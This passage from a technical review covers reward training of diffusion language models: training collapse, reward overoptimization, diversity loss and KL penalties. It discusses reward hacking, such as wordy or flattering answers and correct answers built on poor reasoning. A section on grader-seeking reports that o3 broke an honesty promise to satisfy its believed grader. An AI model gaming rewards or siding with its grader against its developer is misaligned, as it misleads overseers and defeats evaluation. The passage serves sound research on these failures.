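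To test the diagnosis, Zhong and colleagues inflated the ratios for some answers by pairing easy maskings with hard ones, keeping the problems and rewards the same. ESPO, the method with one ratio for the whole answer, collapsed almost immediately. StableDRL kept improving and lost only a little reward. Removing either half of StableDRL also led to collapse, quickly without the clip and more slowly without the new division. A clip setting of 1 or 5 kept training stable, while 100 or 1,000 allowed sudden collapses.

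These experiments show that noisy ratios can make a run collapse, but other results in the same paper suggest further causes. A plain policy gradient with the ratio fixed at 1 also collapsed, as did SPG, which uses no ratio. SPG uses an upper bound on the log-probability for bad answers and a lower bound for good ones. Zhong and colleagues blame its failure on reusing old answers without correcting for changes in the model. ESPO also collapsed late in a normal run, even though it divides the logarithm of the ratio by the answer's length, which greatly reduces the noise.

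Their comparison of gradient spikes is also weaker than it looks. They counted a spike whenever the gradient was more than 30 per cent above its average over the previous 50 steps. Spikes became more frequent before GRPO collapsed and stayed rare with StableDRL. But the GRPO run used grade-school maths and the StableDRL run used Countdown, so the task may explain some of the difference.

StableDRL trained LLaDA-8B for more than 1,000 steps without collapsing. Averaged over three answer lengths, it scored 84.2 per cent on GSM8K and 83.5 per cent on Countdown, compared with 82.0 and 81.0 per cent for ESPO. These gaps are modest because, according to Zhong and colleagues, methods such as ESPO limit the damage by training only small LoRA matrices or by stopping early. If developers notice a collapse, they have wasted computation but can still release an earlier checkpoint.

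Other work supports the link between noise and instability. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports more stable training after reducing the variance of the estimated log-probability. In *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, Yu, Xu and colleagues add that high rewards from a verifier can amplify inaccurate estimates, so even a perfectly accurate reward can destabilize training.

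### Training collapse: answers from a different distribution

More maskings would reduce the noise but not fix a second problem. A probability ratio corrects for old samples only if its denominator is the probability with which the model actually produced them. Tang and colleagues identify two reasons why masked models fail this condition, a problem they call training-inference mismatch. First, the ELBO is lower than the true log-probability by an amount that varies between answers. Second, the decoder chooses which tokens to keep, usually by confidence, while the ELBO assumes random masks.

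The mismatch can be severe for an answer like "In San Angeles." A decoder that fills both blanks at once produces this answer fairly often. But the ELBO also includes maskings in which "San" is visible and "Angeles" is blank, where an accurate denoiser gives "Angeles" almost no probability. A small change in the weights can multiply such a small probability many times over, so the ratio is very unstable. The answer is wrong, so its advantage is negative, and GRPO's clip doesn't limit a high ratio when the advantage is negative.

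Tang and colleagues' method, GDSD, removes the ratio. It generates answers with the usual decoder, masks them at random, and minimizes

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0 \mid x_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_0 \mid x_t)} - \psi A\right)^2 + \beta\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0 \mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid x_t)}\right)^2$$

where $x_t$ is the masked copy and $\psi$ controls how strongly the advantage $A$ changes the model. If $\psi A$ is 0.5, the first term raises the log-probability of the answer's masked tokens by 0.5 and then stops. For a bad answer with $\psi A = -0.5$, it lowers the log-probability by the same amount. No estimate passes through an exponential, so an error of 5 remains an error of 5 instead of becoming a factor of 148.

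An optional step, token-level logit centralization, subtracts the average log-probability over the vocabulary at each position, which removes an unknown normalizing constant that the simpler version ignores. The table shows average test accuracy in per cent. The Sudoku, Countdown, GSM8K and MATH500 problems use the same kinds of reward in training and testing, while the code models trained on a separate set of problems.

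| Model and task | ESPO | GDSD | GDSD with centralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, Sudoku | 71.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 |
| Dream-7B, Countdown | 66.8 | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| LLaDA-8B, Sudoku | 86.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, Countdown | 81.0 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, MATH500 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| LLaDA-8B, MBPP (code) | 42.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 |

GDSD's training rewards were also steadier than those of the ELBO-based methods on the planning and coding tasks. Tang and colleagues' conclusion that it bypasses the mismatch entirely is slightly too strong. GDSD no longer needs a ratio between the wrong distributions, but it still trains on random masks and generates text with a confidence-based decoder. The results support the narrower claim that reward training works well without using the ELBO in place of the log-probability.

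### Training collapse: several algorithms under the same conditions

Papers that introduce a method usually compare it with older ones under settings that suit the new method. Yang and colleagues had less reason to favour one algorithm, because their framework, DARE, reimplements many. All runs used groups of eight answers and no KL penalty, and methods that estimate the ELBO from random maskings used 16 maskings per answer. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Coupled-GRPO scores each answer with two masked copies, CJ-GRPO follows the decoder's trajectory, and BGPO optimizes a lower bound that takes less memory.

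| Model and task | Before training | diffu-GRPO | Coupled-GRPO | CJ-GRPO | SPG | BGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | 76.5 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 83.5 | 82.3 |
| LLaDA-8B, Countdown | 16.8 | 10.7 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, Sudoku | 26.2 | 31.8 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 27.9 | 42.6 |
| Dream-7B, GSM8K | 77.2 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 59.4 | 83.9 |
| Dream-7B, MATH | 39.6 | 49.7 | 40.4 | 50.7 | 25.2 | 48.9 |
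| Dream-7B, HumanEval | 57.9 | 60.7 | 61.6 | 58.5 | 17.7 | 56.7 |

On Countdown, the rewards of diffu-GRPO, SPG and BGPO became unstable and then fell sharply, and all three models ended up worse than before training. SPG also lowered Dream's HumanEval score by 40 points. When BGPO trained LLaDA on maths, the reward collapsed late in training, but the reported accuracy is still above the starting point, possibly because the tested checkpoint came from before the collapse.

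Yang and colleagues conclude that ELBO-based methods are more fragile because estimates from a limited number of maskings are noisy. This fits the failures of SPG and BGPO, but not every result in the table. Sixteen maskings is already several times the number many methods use. Diffu-GRPO also collapsed on Countdown, although its one-step estimate has little noise, so the bias of that estimate may have caused the collapse.

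Whether training collapses also depends on the settings. In the results that Zhong and colleagues compile, SPG averages 69.9 per cent on Countdown with the same base model, and diffu-GRPO reaches 32.1 per cent, so neither algorithm always collapses on this task. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether a KL penalty would have prevented the failures in their runs.

### Overoptimization: few direct tests

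A developer who watched only the training reward would notice all these collapses but would miss overoptimization.

The nearest case in the large masked models is GDSD's optional centralization step, which made LLaDA's training reward more stable but lowered its average accuracy on new Countdown problems from 83.1 to 80.4 per cent. Accuracy rose from 82.4 to 85.6 per cent for answers of 128 tokens but fell from 82.8 to 75.0 per cent for answers of 512. Tang and colleagues suspect that centralization helps the model fit the training reward but also makes it overfit to details of the training tasks.

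This is weak evidence of overoptimization. It compares two methods' final scores and doesn't show test accuracy peaking and then declining within a single run. The reward is an exact check, so the model had no errors in a learned score to exploit. Ordinary overfitting, where a model does better on its training problems than on new ones, would explain the result equally well. On Dream, the same step raised accuracy on both Countdown and Sudoku.

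Kang, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduce LFPO, a method similar to DiffusionNFT, in *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment*. LFPO generates answers, then returns to the partly masked intermediate texts and shifts the model's token predictions towards those of successful answers and away from those of failed ones. Keeping the model near a slowly updated reference should limit overoptimization somewhat, but they concede that reward hacking and benchmark overfitting are a persistent challenge. They also restrict LFPO to verifiable rewards and say that it doesn't easily extend to models of human preference.

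Their code experiments are some evidence against benchmark overfitting. They trained on one collection of programming problems and tested on others, and the average score rose from 55.1 to 60.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2 over five random seeds. But the score on the hardest benchmark barely changed, from 12.2 to 12.9. Coupled-GRPO, a method they compared, gained 3.0 points on average but lost 1.4 on that benchmark. These small changes on the hardest benchmark may be due to chance, but an average over easier tests could hide real overfitting.

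Tests on new problems can reveal some exploits. If a maths reward gives one point for the correct format and another for the correct answer, a model that perfected the format but stopped solving problems could still earn half the reward, but its test accuracy would fall. Accuracy would not reveal a model that reached correct answers through invalid reasoning, or one that padded its answers without changing the result. The studies of collapse mostly measured rewards and final accuracy. They document no exploit of a format or length reward, but they would probably have missed one that did not lower accuracy.

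The clearest case of overoptimization in a diffusion language model is still the small continuous model trained against a frozen critic. Its training relied on gradients that ordinary training of masked models doesn't use.

None of these studies ran the equivalent experiment on a large masked model, which would use a learned preference reward with ordinary policy gradients and track human ratings throughout. Zhong et al., Tang et al., Yang et al. and Kang et al. used verifiable rewards for their policy gradient or similar runs. SEPO used a learned preference reward, but only on a small model, and its reported win rates don't show whether quality peaked during training. The lack of documented overoptimization is therefore not evidence that masked models resist it.

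### Diversity: does a free order narrow the search?

For maths and code, researchers often measure diversity with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples for a problem are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the problems. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50 per cent. Another model solves every problem 30 per cent of the time, so its pass@1 is only 30 per cent, but its pass@8 is 94 per cent. Reward training that turned the second model into the first would raise ordinary accuracy and lose many of the solutions.

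In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare two ways of decoding the same masked models. The usual decoder filled in the tokens it was most confident about first, within blocks of 32 tokens. The other always filled in the leftmost blank. They tested LLaDA, Dream and LLaDA 1.5 on two maths and two coding benchmarks.

With one sample, decoding in free order often did as well as left-to-right decoding or better. As the number of samples grew, left-to-right decoding found more correct solutions than free order. With 1,024 samples per problem, LLaDA solved 21.3 per cent of HumanEval problems only when decoding from left to right, and 0.6 per cent only when decoding in free order. Smaller blocks, which give the decoder less freedom, also raised pass@k at 8, 32 and 128 samples.

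The likely reason is that decoding in any order lets the model postpone difficult choices. For example, after a solution establishes that a number is even, the next word could be "Therefore", "Suppose" or "But", each leading to a different argument. A left-to-right decoder must choose one before it writes the rest, but a free-order decoder may skip the word and fill in an easier conclusion further along, after which only "Therefore" fits. Ni and colleagues found that the free-order decoder most often postponed such connecting words. When it filled them in, their entropy was much lower than in left-to-right decoding, although the average entropy over all tokens was similar.

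Reward training did not cause this lack of diversity in the samples. It matters for training, though, because a policy gradient can reinforce only solutions that the model generates. Ni and colleagues treat the original model's pass@k as a guide to what training can achieve, because studies have found that reward training mainly sharpens what a model can already do. They didn't use it to measure how much variety a masked model keeps after training. They limit their conclusion to general maths and coding, since earlier work found that generating tokens in any order helps with puzzles such as Sudoku.

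The proposed method, JustGRPO, generates training answers from left to right. At each position, it gives the denoiser the earlier tokens, masks the rest and takes the predicted probability of the next token. The product of these probabilities is the answer's exact likelihood under this decoding order, so ordinary GRPO needs no ELBO. The table compares accuracy on LLaDA-8B when all methods trained every weight and generated 256 tokens one at a time.

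| Benchmark | JustGRPO | SPG | ESPO | diffu-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 86.9 | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| MATH500 | 45.1 | 41.8 | 40.3 | 39.2 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | – | 42.1 | – |
| MBPP | 52.4 | – | 44.6 | – |

The trained model can still fill in several tokens at once. On MBPP, its lead over the original model grew from 10.6 points with one token per step to 25.5 points with about five. But computing exact probabilities requires a separate prediction for every position. A faster version computes the ratios only for the quarter of tokens with the highest entropy.

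JustGRPO's success doesn't prove that better exploration caused the improvement, because the method also replaces a noisy ELBO estimate with an exact probability. A run that generated answers from left to right but still used the ELBO would help separate the two effects. The accuracy figures come from decoding at temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token, so they don't measure how varied the trained model's answers are.

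### Diversity: the latent diffusion result

By contrast, *LaDi-RL* suggests that diffusion can preserve variety that ordinary reward training loses. Its diffusion process produces only continuous reasoning vectors, and an autoregressive decoder writes the answer from them. During training, a repulsive force pushes the vectors for the same problem apart, most strongly in the early denoising steps.

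The next table gives average results on code benchmarks. The last column is the share of sampled solutions that GPT-5 judged to use distinct strategies.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Distinct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original autoregressive model | 60.6 | 76.4 | 0.29 |
| After GRPO on tokens | 67.7 | 73.2 | 0.18 |
| After reward training with a one-step latent sampler | 35.2 | 44.6 | 0.40 |
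| LaDi-RL | 77.1 | 86.1 | 0.52 |

With GRPO on tokens, a single answer was correct more often, but 128 answers together solved fewer problems, which is the usual sign of diversity loss. LaDi-RL improved both scores. The one-step sampler produced more distinct strategies than the original model but solved far fewer problems, so a high diversity score alone doesn't mean the solutions are useful.

However, the comparison overstates diffusion's contribution. Before reward training, the LaDi-RL model learned to reason with latent vectors through supervised training, which also improved pass@k. The repulsive force helped too, since removing it lowered pass@1 on MBPP from 84.2 to 80.1 per cent. That ablation doesn't include pass@128, so it is unclear how much variety would remain without the force.

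The two papers study different kinds of diffusion, so their results are compatible. LaDi-RL draws fresh noise for each line of reasoning, as an image model does for each picture, and writes the text from left to right. The masked models in *The Flexibility Trap* start from identical blanks and lose variety because of the order in which they fill them. LaDi-RL's result is therefore evidence for continuous latent diffusion with added repulsion, but only weak evidence on whether LLaDA or Dream would keep their variety under reward training.

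## Which image failures should be expected in text?

An image failure should carry over to text if its cause is also present when training a diffusion language model. The cause can lie in the reward, the objective, the optimizer or the medium. Reward models for images and text both learn from a limited set of human comparisons, and maximizing the expected reward favours the highest-scoring outputs in both, so failures caused by the reward or the objective should transfer. The medium is different, and the optimizer is only partly shared because most reward training of masked language models doesn't use the reward's gradient.

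Hardly anyone has trained a large masked diffusion language model on a learned preference score, so the best available evidence comes from autoregressive language models, which also generate text. Reward exploitation occurred in Janus-Pro, which generates images autoregressively, so it doesn't require denoising. If it also occurs in autoregressive language models, it doesn't require images either. It would then be surprising if combining text with denoising prevented it, though only an experiment could rule that out.

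### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization in text using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized language models against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

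In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a_1 - b_1 d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_2 - b_2 \log d)$$

The constants depend on the proxy. Suppose $a_1 = 1$ and $b_1 = 0.25$. The gold score then peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, the score falls to 0.66.

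Best-of-n does not train the language model, so the fall must come from the proxy's errors and the pressure of selecting for a high score, not from a gradient, clipped update or denoising step. Gao and colleagues also found that the gold score depended on the proxy score in a similar way under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Training the proxy on four times as much data helped substantially, but four passes over the same data made no difference. The gold model and the proxies all belonged to the GPT-3 family, so a proxy could differ more from real people than it did from the gold model.

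These results count against Yan and colleagues' view that the root cause of reward hacking in image models is giving every denoising step the same reward. That practice may make the problem worse, but overoptimization can happen without it. Comparing EGSPO with its variant that gives each denoising step its own advantage would test this view directly in text. If Yan and colleagues are right, the variant should produce better answers at the same learned reward.

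A theoretical limit also applies however the model generates its text. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a fraction $p$ of all answers suits a given prompt, a model trained on $M$ comparisons with a KL divergence of at most $K$ can improve the average true reward by no more than

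$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $M$ comes from counting answers. At most $2M$ answers appear in $M$ comparisons, and about $2pM$ of them suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the model can't do better than pick the best of those $2pM$. If $p$ is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.3 standard deviations, and a million raise the limit only to 4.5. With 10,000 comparisons, increasing the divergence beyond about 5.3 doesn't raise the limit.

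In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gold reward. The theory is a simplification, because a real reward model can generalize from one answer to similar ones. It also gives an upper limit on the gain but does not predict a decline. For a masked model, $K$ would have to describe the texts that the decoder actually produces, and the ELBO only approximates their probabilities.

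If errors in the reward cause overoptimization, a better reward model should reduce it even when nothing else changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with a small language model, using a gold reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the researchers collected preferences on the latest model's answers, retrained the proxy reward model on all the data so far, and then trained the language model again from its original weights. In the first round, the gold score eventually fell below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even when the trained model had moved far from the original. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

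Starting each round from the previous round's weights worked much worse. In one such setup, the model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round, despite the newer reward models.

The small continuous diffusion model trained against a critic fits this pattern, since its accuracy collapsed only when the critic stopped learning. The safest prediction is therefore that large masked models will overoptimize a learned reward, although the evidence doesn't show how soon this would begin.

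### The text counterpart of an oversaturated image

Saturation is easy to exploit because a picture can become more colourful without showing anything different. Text has similar features, including length, bullet points, technical vocabulary, a confident tone and flattery.

If someone asks whether they can freeze cooked rice, a good answer is "Yes, but cool it quickly and freeze it the same day." The text counterpart of an oversaturated image would praise the question, spread the same advice over nine bullet points under three headings, call freezing "low-temperature preservation" and end with a summary. One heading or a friendly opening might help an answer win a close comparison, but all these additions together make it tiresome to read without adding useful information.

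*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), likewise groups wordy answers with high-contrast image artifacts. Both are superficial traits that still raise the score when a reward model reduces many human criteria to a single number.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly reward models and AI judges favour such traits. The researchers used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature while changing as little else as possible, and three people compared each of 100 pairs per feature. The models chose the version with more list formatting in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the longer version in 60.1 per cent. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4 per cent of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from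 people's in more than half of the pairs.

Some of this may come from the training data. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54.4 per cent for jargon. A weak tendency in the data can become a strong one in the reward model, much as a mild liking for colour becomes a score that keeps rising with saturation. On the rewritten pairs, feature strength had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice.

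The direction of the bias depends on the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on short and wordy versions of correct maths answers. An older model gave the wordy versions higher scores, while some newer ones overcorrected and penalized them. Similarly, training an image model on HPSv2 makes colours vivid, and training on PickScore makes them fade. Any prediction about whether reward training will make a diffusion language model wordy therefore has to start from the biases of the particular reward model.

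The generator can also limit length bias. Some masked models fill a fixed number of blanks, such as 256, so their answers can't grow beyond that. The reward could then encourage other superficial traits. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found such a shift in a 3-billion-parameter autoregressive model trained with GRPO on a preference reward, minus 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the length penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training-run levels. A fixed number of blanks isn't the same as a penalty, so this result only suggests that masked models could shift in a similar way.

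### What an answer check leaves out

The closest text counterpart to a missing background in an image is a correct final answer with poor reasoning. Checking only the answer can't detect the poor reasoning.

The maths case is less serious, however, because an answer check covers more of what people want from a maths solution than a detector covers of what they want from a picture. Valid reasoning also makes a correct answer more likely, so the reward indirectly encourages it, whereas a rich background does not make detection more likely.

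This indirect support is weakest when a guess is likely to be right. A model that guesses among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, and GRPO reinforces a response with a lucky guess as strongly as one with a real solution. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a guess is right one time in a thousand. Poor reasoning is therefore more likely to survive training on multiple-choice questions than on competition problems with answers of this kind.

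Masked models, which can fill blanks in any order, can also fill in the final answer before the steps that lead to it, and then write steps that fit. Left-to-right decoding makes this harder. Whether reward training encourages it is an open question, and comparing the validity of the reasoning under both decoding orders would help answer it.

Bad reasoning is also harder to notice than a bad image. A missing background is visible at a glance, and Liang and colleagues identified exploits in image models by looking at samples. Finding an invalid step in a long derivation takes time and often expertise. Automated judges can only partly replace human reviewers, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that they favoured vague and flattering answers more than people did. Developers may therefore discover exploitation later in text than in images, even if it is no more common.

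### Diversity loss

The pressure towards similar outputs comes from the objective, and the tilted distribution has the same form for sentences as for pictures. An experiment by Li et al. supports this for text, though with an artificial model. They built a language model to use exactly five styles of solution for database queries and sampled 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with the usual reverse KL penalty, most answers used a single style. A forward KL penalty preserved much more of the variety.

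Ordinary language models show a less uniform pattern. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter autoregressive model, through each stage of training. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learned from the reasoning of two other models, Instruct learned from broader data, and RL-Zero began reward training directly from the base model. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over all tasks.

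| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reward training | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93 |

Average losses of diversity hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, the reward stage alone erased 37 per cent of the base model's diversity in the Instruct version. Some of that loss is only the removal of wrong answers, but on the maths tasks, 57 to 64 per cent of the overall loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers.

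The small losses of diversity elsewhere are weaker evidence that reward training is safe. Training did not change the RL-Zero models' accuracy on GSM8K much; they solved 50 to 61 per cent of the problems, compared with 56 per cent for the base model. Think had already reached 92 per cent after supervised training, so reward training had little room to improve it on that task. As with image models, a fair comparison needs similar gains in reward.

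In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared the variety of correct answers after two kinds of training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct answers. The GRPO model's correct solutions were 15 per cent less varied than the fine-tuned model's, as measured by the share of distinct three-word sequences. Cutting all solutions to the same length reduced the gap only to 14 per cent. But they used only two training runs per method, measured wording instead of strategy, and didn't compare the solutions with the starting model's. They also cite experiments on larger models in which GRPO made token choices more varied, so the size and direction of the effect may depend on the model.

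The difference did not appear in pass@k. With 32 attempts, the GRPO model solved 96.9 per cent of the problems and the other model solved 97.2 per cent. Pass@k depends only on how often attempts succeed, so a model that always writes the same correct solution gets the same score as one that alternates between ten correct solutions. The pass@k results for masked models therefore do not indicate whether their correct solutions are varied.

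Diffusion language models will probably lose diversity when reward training raises their scores substantially, but these studies are too inconsistent to predict how much. The supervised stage's effect on diversity needs to be measured separately, since it may be larger than the reward's. DPO's effect does too, given what it did to Instruct, and the benchmark scores for LLaDA 1.5 don't measure diversity.

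### Failures tied to the optimizer or the medium

If training finds an exploit by following the reward's gradient, that exploit should appear only in text models trained with that gradient. The same applies to problems caused by steep reward gradients, which Kim and Sim smoothed in image training.

Clipping fails in both image and text models, but extrapolating from images would have predicted the wrong result for text. In flow models, probability ratios shift downwards, and the failure of clipping contributes to overoptimization. In masked language models, the ratios are noisy, and the observed result is training collapse.

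Text can't contain warped limbs or noise textures, but a text reward can have the same kind of flaw that lets images with these artifacts score well. Hong and colleagues found artifacts under every reward they tested because none reliably measured physical plausibility. A preference model for text may similarly fail to measure factual accuracy, so a fluent false statement is a plausible counterpart to a well-lit image of a hand with six fingers.

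Meaningless patterns are less likely to carry over from images to text. Policy gradient training can reinforce a meaningless string only after the model samples it, and readers would notice the string at once, unlike tiny pixel changes in an image. Still, RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists repeated rare tokens among the ways that language models exploit reward models.

### Models that represent their grader

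Language models learn from text that describes tests, graders and reward training, so they can infer what a grader is likely to reward and act on that inference. An image model trained on captioned pictures has far less opportunity to learn about grading, so extrapolating from image models would miss this failure.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in OpenAI's o3, an autoregressive model. They used versions saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The method has three steps:

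1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on invented documents which imply that the grader rewards one behaviour and the developer wants the opposite.
2. Fine-tune another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The model's behaviour should change with the developer's supposed preference if it follows the developer, and in the other direction if it follows the grader. Putting the beliefs into the weights also keeps them out of the prompt, where a capable model might recognize a test.

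In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while its choices between other authorities changed little.

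The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the tests covered only coding environments. They still show that a model's beliefs about its grader can cause it to act against its developer's wishes. In oversaturation, training reinforces a particular trick, whereas a model that represents its grader could look for a new trick when the grader changes. It could also pass ordinary evaluations, since Højmark and colleagues note that such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

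This mechanism doesn't depend on generating text from left to right, so a sufficiently capable diffusion language model with similar training could develop the same tendency. The study didn't include such a model. Small research models such as LLaDA-8B may be too weak to show the tendency.

### Predictions for diffusion language models

The strength-of-evidence ratings in the table apply to the predictions for text diffusion, so a failure that is well established in images can still have a weak rating.

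| Failure in images | Cause | Expected in text? | Strength of evidence | Observation that would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality peaks and then falls under a learned reward | Reward | Yes | Strong in autoregressive text, but untested in large masked models | Human ratings keep rising with the reward throughout a long run without a penalty |
| Extreme colours or one favoured style | Reward | Yes, as exaggerated formatting, tone or length | Strong for the biases of reward models, moderate for their effect on training | Training on a reward model with a known bias doesn't strengthen the favoured trait |
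| Missing backgrounds under a detector | Reward | Yes, as poor reasoning behind correct answers, but probably milder | Weak | Expert checks find that reasoning stays equally valid as accuracy rises, even where guessing works |
| Similar outputs for one prompt | Objective and limited sampling | Yes, by an uncertain amount | Moderate, with mixed results in autoregressive text | Correct answers stay as varied as the reference model's after a large gain in reward |
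| Exploits found through the reward's gradient | Optimizer | Only in designs that use the gradient | Moderate, from DNA, proteins and one small language model | Policy gradients find the same exploits equally fast in a masked model |
| Clipping that fails to limit updates towards good outputs | Optimizer | No, noisy ratios cause training collapse instead | Moderate | Ratios in masked models show the same downward shift, and correcting it prevents overoptimization |
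| Warped objects and noise textures | Medium for the form, reward for the tolerance | Not in this form, but false statements are likely | Weak | Meaningless strings become common in high-scoring answers, or factual accuracy holds up under a reward that ignores it |
| None known (acting on beliefs about the grader) | Medium and reward training | Yes, in capable models | Moderate in autoregressive models, none in diffusion models | Capable diffusion models show no greater sensitivity to the grader after extensive reward training |

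## Which remedies carry over to text?

Most of the remedies that helped image models make sense for diffusion language models, but many need something new, such as a text reward model or an estimate of a probability that image models compute exactly. Researchers already use several of these remedies on masked models, but usually to stabilize training or raise accuracy, so the results rarely show whether the remedies reduce overoptimization.

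| Image remedy | Carries over to masked text? | New ingredient | Tried on a diffusion language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Unchanged | None | Yes, mainly to avoid training collapse |
| No division by the standard deviation | Unchanged | None | Yes, in diffu-GRPO |
| LoRA scaling | Unchanged | None | Unclear |
| KL penalty | With a new ingredient | An estimate of the log-probability ratio | Yes, in diffu-GRPO, ESPO and others |
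| Reward ensembles and gated penalties | With a new ingredient | Text reward models with different biases | Unclear |
| Per-step rewards | With a new ingredient | A way to score partly masked text | Yes, in MRO and EGSPO |
| Diversity weighting | With a new ingredient | A measure of how much answers differ | Only related methods, such as the repulsion in LaDi-RL |
| Smoothed reward gradients | Only if training uses reward gradients | Changes to word embeddings instead of pixels | Unclear |
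| Recentred clipping (GRPO-Guard) | No | – | – |
| Extra protection for early denoising steps | Not in the same form | – | – |

### The KL penalty with random starting noise

A KL penalty should lead to the tilted distribution, but in image models it can miss. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, traced the problem to the random starting noise $x_T$. The penalty compares the trained model with the reference model along the trajectory that follows from this noise. Training can change where each starting noise leads, but not how often the sampler draws it. The optimum is therefore

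$$\pi^*(x_T, x_0) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_T, x_0)\,\frac{\exp(\tilde R(x_0)/\beta)}{Z(x_T)}$$

where $Z(x_T)$ is the average of $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$ over the images that the reference model makes from that noise. In the tilted distribution, the denominator would be the same for every image.

Suppose there are two starting noises, each drawn half the time. The reference model draws a daytime scene 90 per cent of the time from one and 10 per cent of the time from the other. The rest are night scenes. Daytime earns a reward of 1 and night earns 0, with β = 0.455, so that $\exp(1/\beta) = 9$. Half of the reference model's pictures show daytime, so daytime scenes would make up 4.5/(4.5 + 0.5) = 90 per cent of the tilted distribution. Under the penalty, the daytime share rises to 99 per cent for one noise and 50 per cent for the other, an average of only 74 per cent. With a deterministic sampler,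 each noise determines the whole picture, so training with this penalty would change nothing.

DPOK's penalty has this form. How large the bias is depends on how much the finished picture still depends on that noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the dependence with what they call a memoryless noise schedule. For a flow model, it sets the sampler's noise during training to

$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{2t}{1-t}$$

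which is enormous at the start and falls to zero at the finished image. The early noise wipes out all trace of $x_T$, so $Z$ becomes a constant. After training, the model can generate without added noise again.

### Why masked text has no such bias

A masked model always starts from the same row of blanks. Writing $\tau$ for a whole denoising trajectory that ends in the text $x_0$, the argument takes three lines:

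$$\begin{aligned}
J_\beta(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R(x_0)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\big) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\tilde R(x_0)/\beta}/Z\big) \\
\pi^*(\tau) &= \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\tilde R(x_0)/\beta}/Z \\
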